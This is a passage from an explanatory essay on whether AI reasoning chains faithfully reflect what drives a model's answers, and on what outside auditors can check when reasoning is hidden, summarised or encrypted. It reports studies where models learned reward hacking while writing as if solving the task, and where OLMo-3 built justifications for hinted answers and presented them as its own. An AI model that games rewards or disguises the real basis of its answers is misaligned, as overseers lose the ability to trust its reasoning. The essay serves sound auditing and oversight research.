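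Two other observations suggest that the pressure does not have to target admissions. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a model trained with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model learned to take shortcuts while writing as if it were solving the problem. Dhoot and colleagues followed the open model OLMo-3 through its training stages. After the first stage, it often worked out the right answer, noticed that the hint conflicted with it, and openly switched to the hinted answer. After the next stage, which trains on preferences between responses, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to construct a justification for the hinted answer and present it as its own. An argument checker would probably prefer reasoning with such a justification to reasoning that openly gives way to the hint.

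Training can also make written reasoning more faithful. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, the three versions that revealed their table of answers came from methods designed to do this. A direct test of argument rewards would train one model with rewards for correct answers alone and another with rewards for correct answers plus a score for the argument's form, then put the same hints in both models' prompts and compare how often their reasoning chains mention the hints.

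### What an outside auditor can check

Most of these tests need the full chain, which outsiders often can't see. Google's *Gemini thinking*, a guide for programmers, says that Gemini returns only its final output by default, with summaries of its reasoning on request. Google Cloud warns that a response may contain no reasoning even with the feature switched on. Other providers encrypt the reasoning, so a customer's program can pass it back to the model but nobody outside the company can read it.

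A summary is a separate text from the chain, usually written by a cheaper model. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that summaries were about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning, and that in 9 of 18 Claude Opus 4.8 chains on competition mathematics, the hidden text stated the answer before deriving it. If a summary omits the waiver, an auditor cannot tell whether the model overlooked it or the waiver was in the chain but left out of the summary.

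The final answer is even less informative than the reasoning text. In Young's experiment, keywords acknowledging the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%, so an auditor who saw only the answers would conclude that this model never mentions hints. The gap between reasoning texts and answers is larger than the shifts in argument type that Henselmans and colleagues found between reasoning and later justification.

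Reconstructing a missing chain of reasoning from the answer doesn't show what produced the answer. *RECAST* (2026) does this for a Claude model whose reasoning is unavailable, and describes the result as a proxy that could still be a rationalisation. The reconstructed chain can be a good argument for rejecting the claim without being evidence of why the model rejected it.

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can check |
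|---|---|
| Answers, or answers with encrypted reasoning | Whether the stated reasons support the answer, and whether changing the file changes it |
| A summary as well | Whether the summary mentions a known influence, but not whether the chain did |
| The full chain | Whether the chain mentions the influence, and whether each step holds up |
| The full chain and control of the model | Whether editing a step changes the answer, and whether the text matches the internal activity |

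The first row is useful because Bürger and colleagues' formula for the share of answers that depend on a piece of information needs only prompts and answers. An auditor could submit several hundred insurance files with and without the remark about the address, compare the rejection rates, and show that the remark affects the decisions, even if all the reasoning is encrypted. This takes many queries, and it gives a rate for the whole set without identifying which policyholders the remark affected. The auditor also has to suspect the remark before testing it.
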